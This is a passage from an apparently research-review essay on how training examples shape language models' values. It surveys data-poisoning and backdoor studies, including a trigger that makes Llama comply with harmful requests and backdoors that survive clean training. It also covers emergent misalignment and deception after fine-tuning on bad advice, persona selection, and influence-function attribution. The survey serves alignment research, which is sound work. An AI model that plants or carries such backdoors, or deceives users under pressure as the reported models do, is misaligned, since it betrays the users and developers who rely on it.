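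This is still a hypothesis, but it would help explain why the planted examples' share of the data matters so little. A larger dataset puts more clean batches between the planted examples without reducing the number of updates that include one. The hypothesis would also fit the stronger effect of three passes over the smaller set of stories.

Clean data had more effect when it came after the planted examples. Once the German backdoor worked nearly every time, Souly and colleagues trained the model on clean data alone for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed in the planted examples, but they compared only three mixtures and drew no conclusion about why. They did not test whether backdoors from pretraining would survive realistic post-training.

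The number of planted examples also mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning. The planted examples taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. For a given number of planted examples, increasing the ordinary data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the success rate. The same was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### A trigger has no opposing examples

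Souly and colleagues used harmless instructions as their ordinary fine-tuning data. For every planted example, they also included one refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. Because the refusals lacked the trigger, they didn't contradict the planted examples. Every example with the trigger showed the same behavior, as in the unanimous version of the grief data.

For general honesty, by contrast, the examples' share of the data can matter more than their number. A preference dataset may contain 100 pairs that reward honesty about a dead cat and thousands that reward flattery about a business plan. If the model treats these as the same kind of situation, the pairs pull against each other, as split verdicts on a single prompt do. The same applies to SFT. If a quarter of the answers to a certain kind of medical question are wrong and nothing in the question indicates which ones,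 the model that fits the data best gives a wrong answer a quarter of the time. But if the questions with wrong answers all contain a recognisable cue, the model can learn both patterns, and a small number of examples may be enough.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, give an example where share matters because the damage is general. They corrupted a controlled share of the pretraining tokens and compared each model with a clean counterpart. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text was approximately

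Δ = C × ε^a

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are constants fitted to the results. Both drifted with model size and training time, so the formula is not a universal law. But for a given model and length of training, a smaller corrupted share does less damage. A fixed number of bad documents would therefore matter less in a larger dataset, unlike Souly and colleagues' planted documents.

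Values probably lie between these extremes. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), which reports on training models to be compassionate towards animals, acknowledges that such a general tendency may need more data than a gibberish trigger. It adds that compassion conflicts less with ordinary fine-tuning than gibberish does, and cites work that changed models' alignment with under 1% of pretraining tokens. Sencar and colleagues' Islamic ethics examples also worked at a tiny share of the data, but there were thousands of them, and few of the other examples probably taught a contrary view of the same questions.

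There is less evidence from preference data. Rando and Tramèr (2023) found that planted examples failed to produce a universal backdoor through RLHF when they made up less than about 5% of the preference data. Souly and colleagues point out that earlier post-training studies didn't examine how results changed with the mixture of clean and planted data, and often reported only the planted examples' share. The 5% figure could therefore reflect a minimum number of examples rather than a minimum share. It may also matter that preference data influences the model indirectly, through a reward model.

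### When clean data strengthens the lesson

Extra clean data can even strengthen a planted trait. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on requests for the name of a bird. In the planted examples, the user was called Michael and the answer was an obsolete American bird name from 1838. In the clean examples, the user was called James or Alice and the answer was a current name.

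After training on 600 planted examples alone, Qwen3-8B showed a nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from a user named Michael. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised this to 71.9%, while users with other names rarely saw the persona. The AI judge was somewhat lenient, but that can't easily explain such a large increase. When Clarke and colleagues fixed the total at 5,000 examples, the persona was strongest at intermediate shares of planted examples and nearly disappeared when the data was all clean or all planted.

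Their explanation is that the planted examples are ambiguous on their own. The name Michael and the request for a bird always appear together, so the model can attribute the old-fashioned style to the request. Clean examples contain the same request without the style, which leaves the name as the better explanation. A simple regression model gives the fraction of the trait that appears after the trigger as

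L = 1 / [1 + c/n + c/(a + qk)]

Here n is the number of planted examples and k is the number of clean ones. The number q measures how closely the clean examples resemble the planted ones, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. The constants a and c represent the pressure to stay close to the original model.

The researchers illustrate their model with a = 50 and c = 1,500. At these values, 5,000 planted examples alone produce 3% of the trait. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises this to 76%, but adding 100,000 unrelated ones leaves it at 3%. With the same matched clean data, 500 planted examples produce 25% and 100 produce 6%. In this model, the number of planted examples limits how much of the trait can appear, and the clean data determines how close the result comes to that limit.

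The experiments broadly follow that pattern. In a related test with 100,000 clean examples, Qwen3-8B needed about 500 planted examples to learn a trait. The same share could produce a strong effect in a large dataset and none in a small one. The formula doesn't explain everything, since one model learned the trait from planted examples alone once it had about 50,000.

A topic might work like a trigger. Suppose the 100 grief pairs sit among thousands of similar conversations about disappointments, in which labelers chose comfort. Those conversations could help the model learn to be honest specifically with bereaved users, while making it less honest in general. Nobody has tested this with such preference pairs.

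### The share at which misalignment appears

Studies of emergent misalignment bear more directly on values because they test how a model behaves outside the tasks it was trained on. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on mixtures of good and bad answers, keeping each dataset at 6,000 examples. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions, such as what they would do as ruler of the world, and counted answers that showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

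Subtly wrong health advice caused misalignment once it made up 25% of the data, while insecure code caused only mild misalignment at 75%. One reason for the difference may be that models trained on code tend to answer in code, which the grader did not count as misaligned.

*How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (Ouyang, T and Jin, 2025) found higher thresholds with the same model and dataset size. Wrong answers about finance, health or law caused noticeable broad misalignment only when they made up more than 75% of the data. Mixtures of correct and incorrect code had no effect on broad misalignment. These results don't support the warning in the paper's conclusion of a dramatic loss of safety at 10% wrong data.

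In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found effects at much lower shares. They mixed wrong medical answers into general instruction data and tested whether models would contradict their own beliefs under pressure, for example when asked to promote an unsafe product. When wrong answers made up 1% of the data, Qwen2.5-7B's honesty score fell by 25% relative to the original model, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell by 8%.

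| Study | Bad examples | Rest of the data | Share at which the effect appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Subtly wrong health advice | Correct health advice | 25% (1,500 examples) |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | Secure code | 75% (4,500 examples) |
| Ouyang, T and Jin | Wrong finance, health or legal answers | Correct answers in the same field | Above 75% (over 4,500 examples) |
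| Ouyang, T and Jin | Wrong code | Correct code | No effect in mixtures up to 90% |
| Hu and colleagues | Wrong medical answers | General instructions | 1%, for honesty under pressure |

The type of competing data may explain part of this spread. In the first two studies, the researchers replaced each bad answer they removed with a good answer in the same field, so good answers increased as bad ones decreased. Hu and colleagues' general instructions mostly had nothing to do with medicine. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) supports this explanation. Adding unrelated chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice reduced misalignment slightly in some cases but didn't eliminate it, and the type of advice mattered far more than the mixing. However, the studies in the table also used different models and tests, so they can't confirm this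 explanation or rule it out. None of them varied the amount of good data while keeping the number of bad examples fixed, as Souly and colleagues did.

The lowest thresholds also need the most caution. On a separate test of deception, Hu and colleagues report clear misalignment with 2% bad data for Qwen and 30% for Llama, but neither result establishes a threshold. Qwen's deception rate with 2% bad data was 22.8%, about one point above the original model's. Llama's rate reached 30.6% with 30% bad data, then fell to 26.7% with 50%, almost the same as before fine-tuning.

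Ghafouri and colleagues fine-tuned models on two odd but harmless datasets, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other scatological ones. A standard AI judge classed 5.9% and 4.5% of the coherent answers as misaligned, similar to the 4.0% that another study reported after training on deliberately bad code. A misalignment rate of about 5% may therefore show only that fine-tuning has made a model strange.

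A score of zero can also be misleading, since Dubiński and colleagues found that misalignment may reappear when a prompt resembles the bad examples. Wang and colleagues tracked a pattern of internal activity associated with toxic characters. It rose substantially when only 5% of the data, or 300 examples, was bad, although tests of the model's answers did not yet show any misalignment.

They also reversed the experiment by fine-tuning a model on secure code after 6,000 examples of insecure code had made it misaligned. About 120 secure examples reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, even though they made up only 2% of the code examples across both rounds of fine-tuning. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the score to 0.5%. A few good examples could outweigh thousands of earlier bad ones because they came last and had no bad ones mixed in.

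## Do a few examples teach a value or bring out one the model already has?

Eighteen examples can be enough to give a model a trait, and about 120 good ones can undo most of the damage from thousands of bad ones. Such small numbers are hard to explain if fine-tuning has to build a value from nothing, but they make more sense if the model already learned the behaviour in pretraining, along with many others, and the examples only bring it out. In that case, a few dozen pairs about grief could be enough, even if the lesson is subtle.

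### A thousand examples, then three

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the best-known version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, the paper's word for post-training, then teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use when responding to users. If that is right, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

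"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" reports fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on just 1,000 examples, without any preference data. Three quarters of the examples came from online communities such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, and the researchers wrote most of the rest. The prompts varied widely, but the answers shared one style. On 300 new prompts, human judges rated the model's answers as good as or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, and as good as or better than those of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback, in 65%. In a separate test on a smaller model, using up to 16 times as much data did not improve results, but using more varied prompts and better answers in the training data did.

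The 1,000 examples included 13 replies that refused all or part of a toxic or malicious request and explained why. The finished model answered 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts safely, but only six of the ten with malicious intent. When a user planned to slip something into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended an antihistamine. Zhou and colleagues didn't test a model without the 13 refusals, so we can't tell how many of the safe answers were due to them.

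Zhou and colleagues did make that comparison for conversations. Adding 30 dialogues to the 1,000 examples raised the proportion of excellent replies in longer conversations from 45.2% to 76.1%. The model could already converse to some degree without the dialogues, which they took as a sign that the ability came from pretraining.

Later that year, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, used a prompt instead of fine-tuning. The prompt was about 1,000 tokens long and contained three sample exchanges and a description of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, followed by the question. GPT models scored the answers from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, clarity and safety. With this prompt, the pretrained Llama-2-70B averaged 4.74, slightly above the 4.67 of the official chat version trained with RLHF. The much smaller Llama-2-7B averaged 4.33,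 slightly below its chat version's 4.47.

They also tried a prompt with the description and only one sample exchange, about renewable energy. The 70-billion-parameter model's safety score was 4.88, compared with 1.50 with neither the description nor any examples. Since the exchange had nothing to do with safety, the description presumably caused most of the increase. The model could evidently already write as a harmless assistant when the prompt described one.

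Lin and colleagues also compared pretrained models with their chat versions token by token. Given the chat model's answer so far, the pretrained model's most likely next token matched the chat model's 77.7% of the time. Most of the larger differences involved words such as "However" and "sorry". Lin and colleagues saw this as direct support for the hypothesis, but it is weaker evidence about values, because a value can depend on very few words. "An earlier visit might have helped" and "An earlier visit wouldn't have helped" differ by one word but are opposite answers to the owner of the dead cat.

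Both studies date from when post-training mostly meant turning a text predictor into a pleasant chatbot, before long reinforcement learning runs on mathematics and code became common.

### Style comes quickly, skill more slowly

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, objected that comparisons between chatbots mostly reward style. They fine-tuned Llama and Mistral models on up to 10,000 examples of skills that have checkable answers, including mathematics and coding. Accuracy P rose with the number of examples D according to a power law,

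P ∝ D^(1/b)

where b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, so progress slows but doesn't stop within the range they tested. When they sorted the mistakes by type, most of the improvement in formatting had come from the first 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling as they added more.

In another test, they fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on either the 1,000 LIMA examples or 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of new problems and the maths model 46.5%, but GPT-4o, as judge, chose the LIMA model's answers in 84.4% of comparisons and the maths model's in 0.24%. This should worry anyone who measures values, because the usual methods also rely on a language model to read the answers. A judge that chooses a friendly wrong solution over a correct one might also mistake warmth towards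 a grieving user for honesty.

Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate the superficial part of post-training from the rest. They defined the superficial part as whatever a change to the model's last layer can capture. The earlier layers condense the text so far into a list of numbers, h, and the last layer multiplies h by a matrix W to score each possible next token. They froze the earlier layers of pretrained Llama 2 models and added a correction to W, trained to match the next-token probabilities of the chat versions. The correction can make "sorry" more likely in a given situation, but it can't improve how the earlier layers interpret the situation.

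| Llama 2 model | Toxicity score (lower is better) | Harm score (lower is better) | Maths accuracy | Truthful and informative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, pretrained | 0.77 | 3.84 | 3.7% | 34% |
| 7B, pretrained with corrected last layer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 14.0% | 66% |
| 7B, chat version | 0.00 | 1.00 | 23.0% | 68% |
| 13B, pretrained | 0.85 | 4.34 | 6.6% | 23% |
| 13B, pretrained with corrected last layer | 0.00 | 1.00 | 22.6% | 55% |
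| 13B, chat version | 0.00 | 1.00 | 32.4% | 71% |

The correction reproduced all of the chat versions' improvement in toxicity and safety, but on average only 58% of their improvement in mathematics and 78% in truthfulness. Chen and colleagues conclude that superficial knowledge is enough for safety and detoxification but not for tasks that need reasoning or knowledge. The evidence that it is not enough is stronger for mathematics than for truthfulness, where the correction brought the smaller model almost level with its chat version.

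Even the safety result is weak evidence about values. A model can do well on harmful requests by refusing them, and it can often refuse by choosing the right opening words. Chen and colleagues found that the pretrained and chat models differed most in roughly the first ten tokens of an answer. A change to those tokens may produce only a habit of refusing, like that of the model that became overcautious about questions such as "Where can I shoot a photo?"

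A superficial change may also need more than a few examples. In the same tests, a Llama 2 7B model fine-tuned on the LIMA data had a harm score of 4.63, worse than the pretrained model's 3.84. The 13 refusals in that data were evidently not enough. The corrected last layer was trained on much more information, the chat model's probabilities for every token.

### Measuring the hypothesis in bits

Supporters and critics of the hypothesis were using different measures of "superficial", such as the number of examples or the part of the network that changed. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put these on a common scale. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ as the length of the shortest program P that reaches that level:

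C(T, δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

C(T, δ | θ) is the same minimum when the program can also use a model's weights θ, which don't count towards its length. The hypothesis is then that, for many useful tasks, the minimum is large without the weights and small with them. A program that solves maths word problems from scratch would have to be very long, but one that can use a pretrained model may need little more than a good prompt.

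No method can compute the shortest program in general, so the researchers searched for short ones. Some contained a compressed prompt, others a compressed set of training examples or a small set of added weights. The shortest program they found gives an upper limit on the true complexity. With a program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, pretrained Olmo 3 32B scored 72.2% on grade-school maths. A program of about 151 kilobytes raised the score to 78.4%, and longer ones did not improve it substantially. Vergara-Browne and colleagues use this to answer Raghavendra and colleagues' objection, arguing that a little information can bring a model close to its best score even if the last few points require far more.

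They also compared models at different stages of training. With random weights, Olmo 3 7B never got above 1.1% on the maths test. The pretrained model reached 67.6%, but only with a program of about 5 million bits. Making the post-trained model's program longer than about 10,000 bits had little further effect. They interpret this to mean that pretraining makes good performance possible and post-training makes it easy to reach.

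But post-training seems to have done more than that. It raised the best maths score found for SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, from 58.4% to 82.8%. Both models' post-training data included training problems for the maths test, which could account for part of the change.

The main tasks were mathematics, translation and following instructions, not values. Someone could apply the same definition to values by collecting questions from grieving users and scoring each answer for honesty. A one-line prompt asking for gentle honesty might score very well, but a prompt asking for comfort, even if that requires dishonesty, would be just as short. Low complexity would mean that the model can easily do either, but wouldn't show which it does without such a prompt.

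### Examples as evidence about a character

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of why a model favours one behaviour over another. To predict text well in pretraining, a model has to represent the personas in it, meaning the traits of the people, fictional characters and machines that appear there. Post-training then refines one of these personas, the Assistant, whose replies the user reads. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as what stays constant across everything one speaker writes. For example, someone may keep the same values while writing formally at work and casually with friends.

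According to this account, each training example is evidence about who is speaking. Training on answer y to prompt x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would give that answer. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities, gives a simple version of the idea. For two personas, A and B, each example multiplies the odds by a ratio:

new odds of A over B = old odds × P(y | x, A) / P(y | x, B)

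The numbers in this example are invented. Let A be a persona who is honest with grieving people even when it hurts, and B the more comforting persona that the model would otherwise adopt. Suppose each honest reply in the training data is 1.5 times as likely to come from A as from B. If the odds of A against B start at 1 to 99, A becomes more likely than B after 12 examples, because 1.5^12 is about 130. If the odds start at 1 to a million, it takes 35 examples.

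| Honest examples | Probability of A, starting at 1 to 99 | Probability of A, starting at 1 to a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.0001% |
| 6 | 10% | 0.001% |
| 12 | 57% | 0.01% |
| 18 | 94% | 0.1% |
| 24 | 99% | 2% |
| 35 | over 99.9% | 59% |

The second starting point is about 10,000 times less favourable but requires only three times as many examples, because the ratios multiply. The change is also fairly sudden. Roe and colleagues saw a similar jump in their model's hopelessness score between 14 and 18 examples. But that score came from an AI judge and isn't a probability, and other learning processes can also produce sudden jumps. In real fine-tuning, unlike in this calculation, the learning rate affects how much each example counts, and near-copies of one example don't provide independent evidence.

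On this account, an example that both personas would give equally often has a ratio of 1 and changes nothing, however many like it the dataset contains. Thousands of pairs about code and recipes would therefore do little to weaken the effect of 100 pairs about grief. The share of grief pairs would matter only if the other data favoured a rival persona. For example, 100 comforting replies that each favoured B by 1.5 to 1 would cancel 100 honest ones, so 112 honest replies would then have the same effect as 12 alone.

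A few revealing examples could also outweigh many ordinary ones. If each reply were 10 times as likely under A as under the alternative, two replies would raise the odds of A from 1 to 99 to slightly better than even. Because a persona is a bundle of traits, the examples should also change behaviour that doesn't appear in them. Marks and colleagues explain emergent misalignment this way. Someone who slips security flaws into a stranger's code for no reason is more likely than most people to be malicious in other ways.

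The best evidence they cite is an experiment that changed only the prompts. When researchers rewrote the insecure-code examples so that the user asked for insecure code, training on them no longer made the model broadly misaligned, even though both datasets had the same number of insecure answers. This difference makes sense if examples are evidence about character, because doing what a user asks is no sign of malice.

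Marks and colleagues describe work that found a direction in a model's internal activity separating the Assistant from other characters. The same direction exists in pretrained models, where it appears to represent helpful, professional humans. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that researchers can detect emotional content from the internal activity of pretrained models as accurately as from that of instruction-tuned ones. These findings suggest that the components of a persona exist before post-training, though post-training may still add to them. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that features carried over from pretraining may simply be the easiest for researchers to interpret.

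If the Assistant comes from pretraining, the developer may not have chosen all of its values. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, along with their values. A persona originating in pretraining could also help explain why some assistant traits return after training on code alone.

### What would count against the persona account

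In *the persona selection model*, a LessWrong discussion, one commenter objected that the account could have explained the opposite result equally well. If training on insecure code had left the model well-behaved, supporters could have said that it had correctly inferred a careless but decent programmer, since most people who write such code are careless, not malicious. The commenter called for surprising predictions made in advance.

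One of the persona account's authors replied that the flaws in the training data look deliberate, because the assistant adds them for no apparent reason. The commenter disagreed, saying that many developers make similar mistakes every day. In the illustration, low starting odds for malice would not settle the matter, since enough examples can overcome them. The answer depends on how much more likely a malicious programmer is than a careless one to produce each example, and neither side had measured that ratio. The author's second example is harder to dispute. After training on archaic bird names, a model claimed that the United States has 38 states. It is hard to think of a modern character whom those names would fit better than a nineteenth-century one.

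A fair test would estimate the ratios before fine-tuning. Researchers could describe several characters to the pretrained model, measure the probability it assigns to each training answer under each description, and predict which persona fine-tuning will bring out and roughly how many examples that will take. The account would be less plausible if training brought out a persona that made the answers less likely, or if a persona's rarity in pretraining had no effect on the number of examples needed.

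Another kind of counterexample would be stable behaviour that resembles no person or character in the pretraining data. Marks and colleagues attribute some strange errors, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to a model that isn't capable enough to play its character well. That's plausible, but the more behaviour they explain this way, the harder their account becomes to refute. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the account covers.

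The simple version is incomplete. The stories about human helpers in *Story Imprinting* contained no direct evidence about the Assistant, so a trait can apparently pass from one character to another just because they resemble each other.

The other finding comes from *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026), which compares how often fine-tuned models show a persona inside and outside the subject area of their training. The two rates often follow a straight line after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve. The slope depends on which layers the researchers train. An unsafe persona spread more readily to other subjects when they updated only early layers than when they updated only later ones. How far a lesson spreads therefore depends on how training changes the network, as well as on what the examples imply about a character.

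### Leanings that survive preference training

Reward models can also show what remains from pretraining, because they usually start as copies of language models. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten open reward models to score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?". They then checked whether more common English words received higher scores.

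More common words scored higher in all ten models when the question asked for the "best" thing, in eight for the "greatest" and in seven for the "worst". Positive words are more common in general, which could have produced part of this pattern. After the researchers controlled for how positive or negative each word was, the effect remained in two models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". They suggest that the preference for common words comes from pretraining, where predicting those words more often is correct. The evidence is only a correlation across single words, but it suggests that a word's frequency in ordinary text can affect a score meant to reflect human preferences.

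A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), examined values more directly by comparing reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships, such as "love". The pretrained language models showed the same difference. The difference was moderate, and both families still gave words about relationships some of their highest scores.

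The researchers then trained their own reward models from both starting points on the same preference pairs. The gap shrank early in training and then levelled off, and reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 pairs. In another test, 100,000 pairs did not close the gap between models based on Alibaba's Qwen and either of the other families.

This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which a few dozen examples changed a model's behaviour, because those examples all demonstrated the trait in question. The preference pairs came from general collections that weren't designed to address whether freedom matters more than love, and most of them probably carried little evidence on that question. A few hundred pairs that directly contrasted the two values might have had a larger effect, but the study didn't test that.

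## Do examples of the same behaviour carry equal weight?

One example may change a model far more than another example of the same behaviour. If so, a developer who only counts the examples will know little about their effect. Data attribution is an attempt to estimate that effect for each example.

### What an influence function estimates

The direct way to measure what one preference pair contributed is to retrain the model without it and compare the two models. Doing this for every pair in a dataset of 10,000 would take 10,000 training runs. An influence function estimates the effect of removing each pair from a single trained model. The method comes from robust statistics, which studies how to keep a few odd data points from distorting an analysis. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning and used it for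 tasks such as finding errors in datasets. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters.

The influence of a training example z is

I(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

where θ stands for the trained model's weights and f is a number that measures the behaviour, such as the log-probability of the honest reply about the cat. Dividing I(z) by the number of training examples gives the predicted change in f from adding a second copy of z. Reversing the sign gives the predicted change from removing z.

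The rightmost term in the formula, the gradient ∇L(z, θ), describes how the loss on the example changes with each model parameter. It is large when the model still gets the example wrong and close to zero once the model has learned it. For a DPO pair, the gradient includes the pair's weight, σ(−m).

H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves in each direction. The curvature is high in directions where many examples constrain the weights, so multiplying by H⁻¹ makes a push in those directions smaller. The same push moves the weights further in directions that few examples constrain.

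Finally, ∇f(θ) converts the change in the weights into a change in behaviour. A pair that changes the weights a lot still has no influence on honesty if the honest reply doesn't depend on those weights. The formula has a minus sign because training moves the weights against the gradient.

### Ten rare examples and 990 common ones

Ridge regression is simple enough to compare these estimates with exact answers. It predicts a number by giving each feature of the input a weight, and it chooses the weights that minimise the squared errors plus a penalty on large weights. Suppose that 990 examples have a common feature, 10 have a rare one, and the correct output is always 1. No example has both features, so the two weights don't affect each other. With a penalty of 10, a feature with n examples gets the weight w that minimises

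n(1 − w)² + 10w²

which is w = n/(n + 10). The common feature's weight is 990/1,000, or 0.99, and the rare feature's is 10/20, or 0.50. The model has almost fully learned the common feature and only half learned the rare one.

Removing one rare example lowers the rare weight to 9/19, a drop of about 0.026. That is about 2,600 times as large as the 0.00001 drop in the common weight from removing one common example.

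The influence function gives almost the same answer, an estimated ratio of 2,500, which is the product of two factors of 50. The first comes from the model's error, which is 0.50 on a rare example and 0.01 on a common one, so the rare example's gradient is 50 times as large. The second comes from the curvature, which is proportional to n + 10. This is 20 for the rare feature and 1,000 for the common one, so a gradient of the same size moves the rare weight 50 times as far.

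| | Rare feature | Common feature |
|---|---|---|
| Number of examples | 10 | 990 |
| Learned weight | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Drop after removing one example | 0.026 | 0.00001 |
| Influence estimate for one example | 0.025 | 0.00001 |
| Sum of the estimates for all examples | 0.25 | 0.0099 |
| Drop after removing all examples | 0.50 | 0.99 |

Each rare example matters far more than each common one. But the model has learned the common feature better, and deleting all the common examples would do about twice as much damage as deleting all the rare ones. The estimates for single examples, however, add up to a total 25 times as large for the rare examples as for the common ones.

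These results depend on the penalty, which represents anything that stops a model from fully learning from its data, such as DPO's pull towards the reference model or a short training run. With a penalty of 0.1, ten examples bring the rare weight to 0.99, and removing one lowers it by only about 0.001. The results also depend on the features being independent. If the ten rare examples had shared the common feature, each would have had as little effect as each of the other 990. Similarly, a pair about grief has less influence if the model already learns honesty about bad news from many other pairs.

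Vitaly Feldman made a related argument about classification in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019). Many datasets have a long tail, meaning they contain a few common subpopulations and many rare ones, some of which appear only once. To predict well on a subpopulation with only one example, the model has to memorise that example's label. Memorising it brings little benefit if similar cases hardly ever come up again, but there is no way to tell from the training data how often they will.

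In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020), Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang compared models trained on different subsets of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They found 1,462 test photographs on which at least one training example had a significant effect. For 1,298 of these, or 89%, only one training example did. This is strong evidence that a single example can decide how a model treats similar cases. However, the 1,462 photographs made up under 3% of the test set, and a photograph's label is much simpler than a value.

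### Cheaper estimates and what they leave out

For a model with 7 billion parameters, H would have about 5 × 10^19 entries, far too many to store or invert. The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss, but training usually stops earlier for large models. Grosse and colleagues therefore replace H with a simplified matrix that they can always invert. The estimate now describes how the finished model would change if it trained a little further with extra weight on one example, while staying close to its current weights and outputs. It may miss larger changes to the model that the example helped cause earlier in training.

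Even the simplified matrix is too big to use directly. Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC) treats each layer of the network separately and assumes that the layer's incoming signals are independent of the gradients at its output, so it can replace the layer's matrix with two much smaller ones. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, so its full matrix would have 256 trillion entries, while the two smaller ones have 16 million each. EK-FAC, the eigenvalue-corrected version, keeps the main directions of these matrices but remeasures how much the gradients vary along each one. In tests on models of up to 810 million parameters, Grosse and colleagues found EK-FAC about as accurate as an older and much slower method.

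Gradient similarity compares the example's gradient with the gradient of the behaviour, without using H. In the ridge example, this captures the 50-fold difference in error but misses the 50-fold difference in curvature. Researchers often also scale all the gradients to the same length, so that only their directions count. This also removes the difference in error, so every example appears equally influential on its own feature. Such scores can show which examples push towards a behaviour, but they may hide the extra influence that rare examples have.

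Activation probes are faster still because they don't need gradients. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, derive them from the influence formula in steps. They choose a vector v, a direction in the model's internal activity that represents a trait such as malice, and use the activity along v as the behaviour f. This is the method they call Concept Influence. They then drop H and the terms that relate weights to activity. What remains is approximately

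score(z) = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here, a is the model's internal activity on an answer, y is the training answer to prompt x, and y′ is the answer the model would have given on its own. The score is high when the training answer expresses more of the trait than the model's own answer. The simplest probe leaves out y′ too, so it can give a high score to an example that would teach the model nothing new.

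Scoring 1,000 examples took Kowal and colleagues 1,161 seconds with influence functions, 142 with the difference between answers and 57 with the simplest probe. The probes worked well when the training data resembled the test questions, but when the bad examples were mistakes in maths problems and the trait was malice, the simplest probe sometimes failed to find them. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradients when the training data and test questions differ a lot, and probes when they are similar. The probes all leave out H, so their scores don't account for how many other examples teach the same behaviour.

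Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested whether the highest scores go to the right examples. They trained small language models with and without all the sentences containing a certain grammatical construction, and kept the test sentences that only the model trained on the full data handled correctly. For each test sentence, they checked how many of the ten highest-scoring training sentences contained the construction. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% did. For reflexives, as in "The boy hurt himself", at most 30% did, although a simple keyword search found the right sentences every time. Of the three methods they compared, K-FAC was the most consistent and gradient similarity the weakest.

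Many of the apparent misses were still relevant. A sentence like "the boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, so a count of sentences with reflexives would leave it out, but it could help a model learn which pronoun goes with "boy".

### Five thousand nine hundred pieces of bad advice

Estimates for pretraining data suggest that some text sequences influence a model's answers much more than others. Grosse and colleagues found that the top 1% of the sequences they searched accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence on a model's answer, depending on the answer. Even so, in the eight cases they plotted, adding another copy of any single sequence would have multiplied the answer's probability by less than 2.7. They didn't check these estimates by retraining the models, which would have been too expensive.

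Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) did retrain, in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. Their study, from the AI research group EleutherAI, used three of Wang and colleagues' datasets of wrong advice, on cars, careers and education. They fine-tuned the SFT version of Olmo 3 7B on 5,900 examples from one dataset at a time, then asked 44 questions, most of them unrelated to the advice, ten times each. Another language model scored the answers from 0 to 9, and scores below 3 counted as misaligned. Over 95% of the answers were aligned before this fine-tuning, but about 45% were misaligned after training on the career advice.

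Paulo and colleagues scored the training examples by using EK-FAC on the fine-tuned model's own answers. They gave aligned and misaligned answers opposite signs, which kept examples from scoring highly just because they looked like advice. They then removed some of the data, retrained the model from the same starting point with 12 combinations of random settings, and measured misalignment again.

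| Career advice used for training | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|
| All 5,900 examples | About 45% |
| All but a random 20% | About 45% |
| All but the most influential 20% | About 40% |
| All but the least influential 20% | Nearly 55% |
| A random 5% | Slightly higher than with all the examples |
| A chosen 5% | From about 20% to about 60%, depending on the choice |

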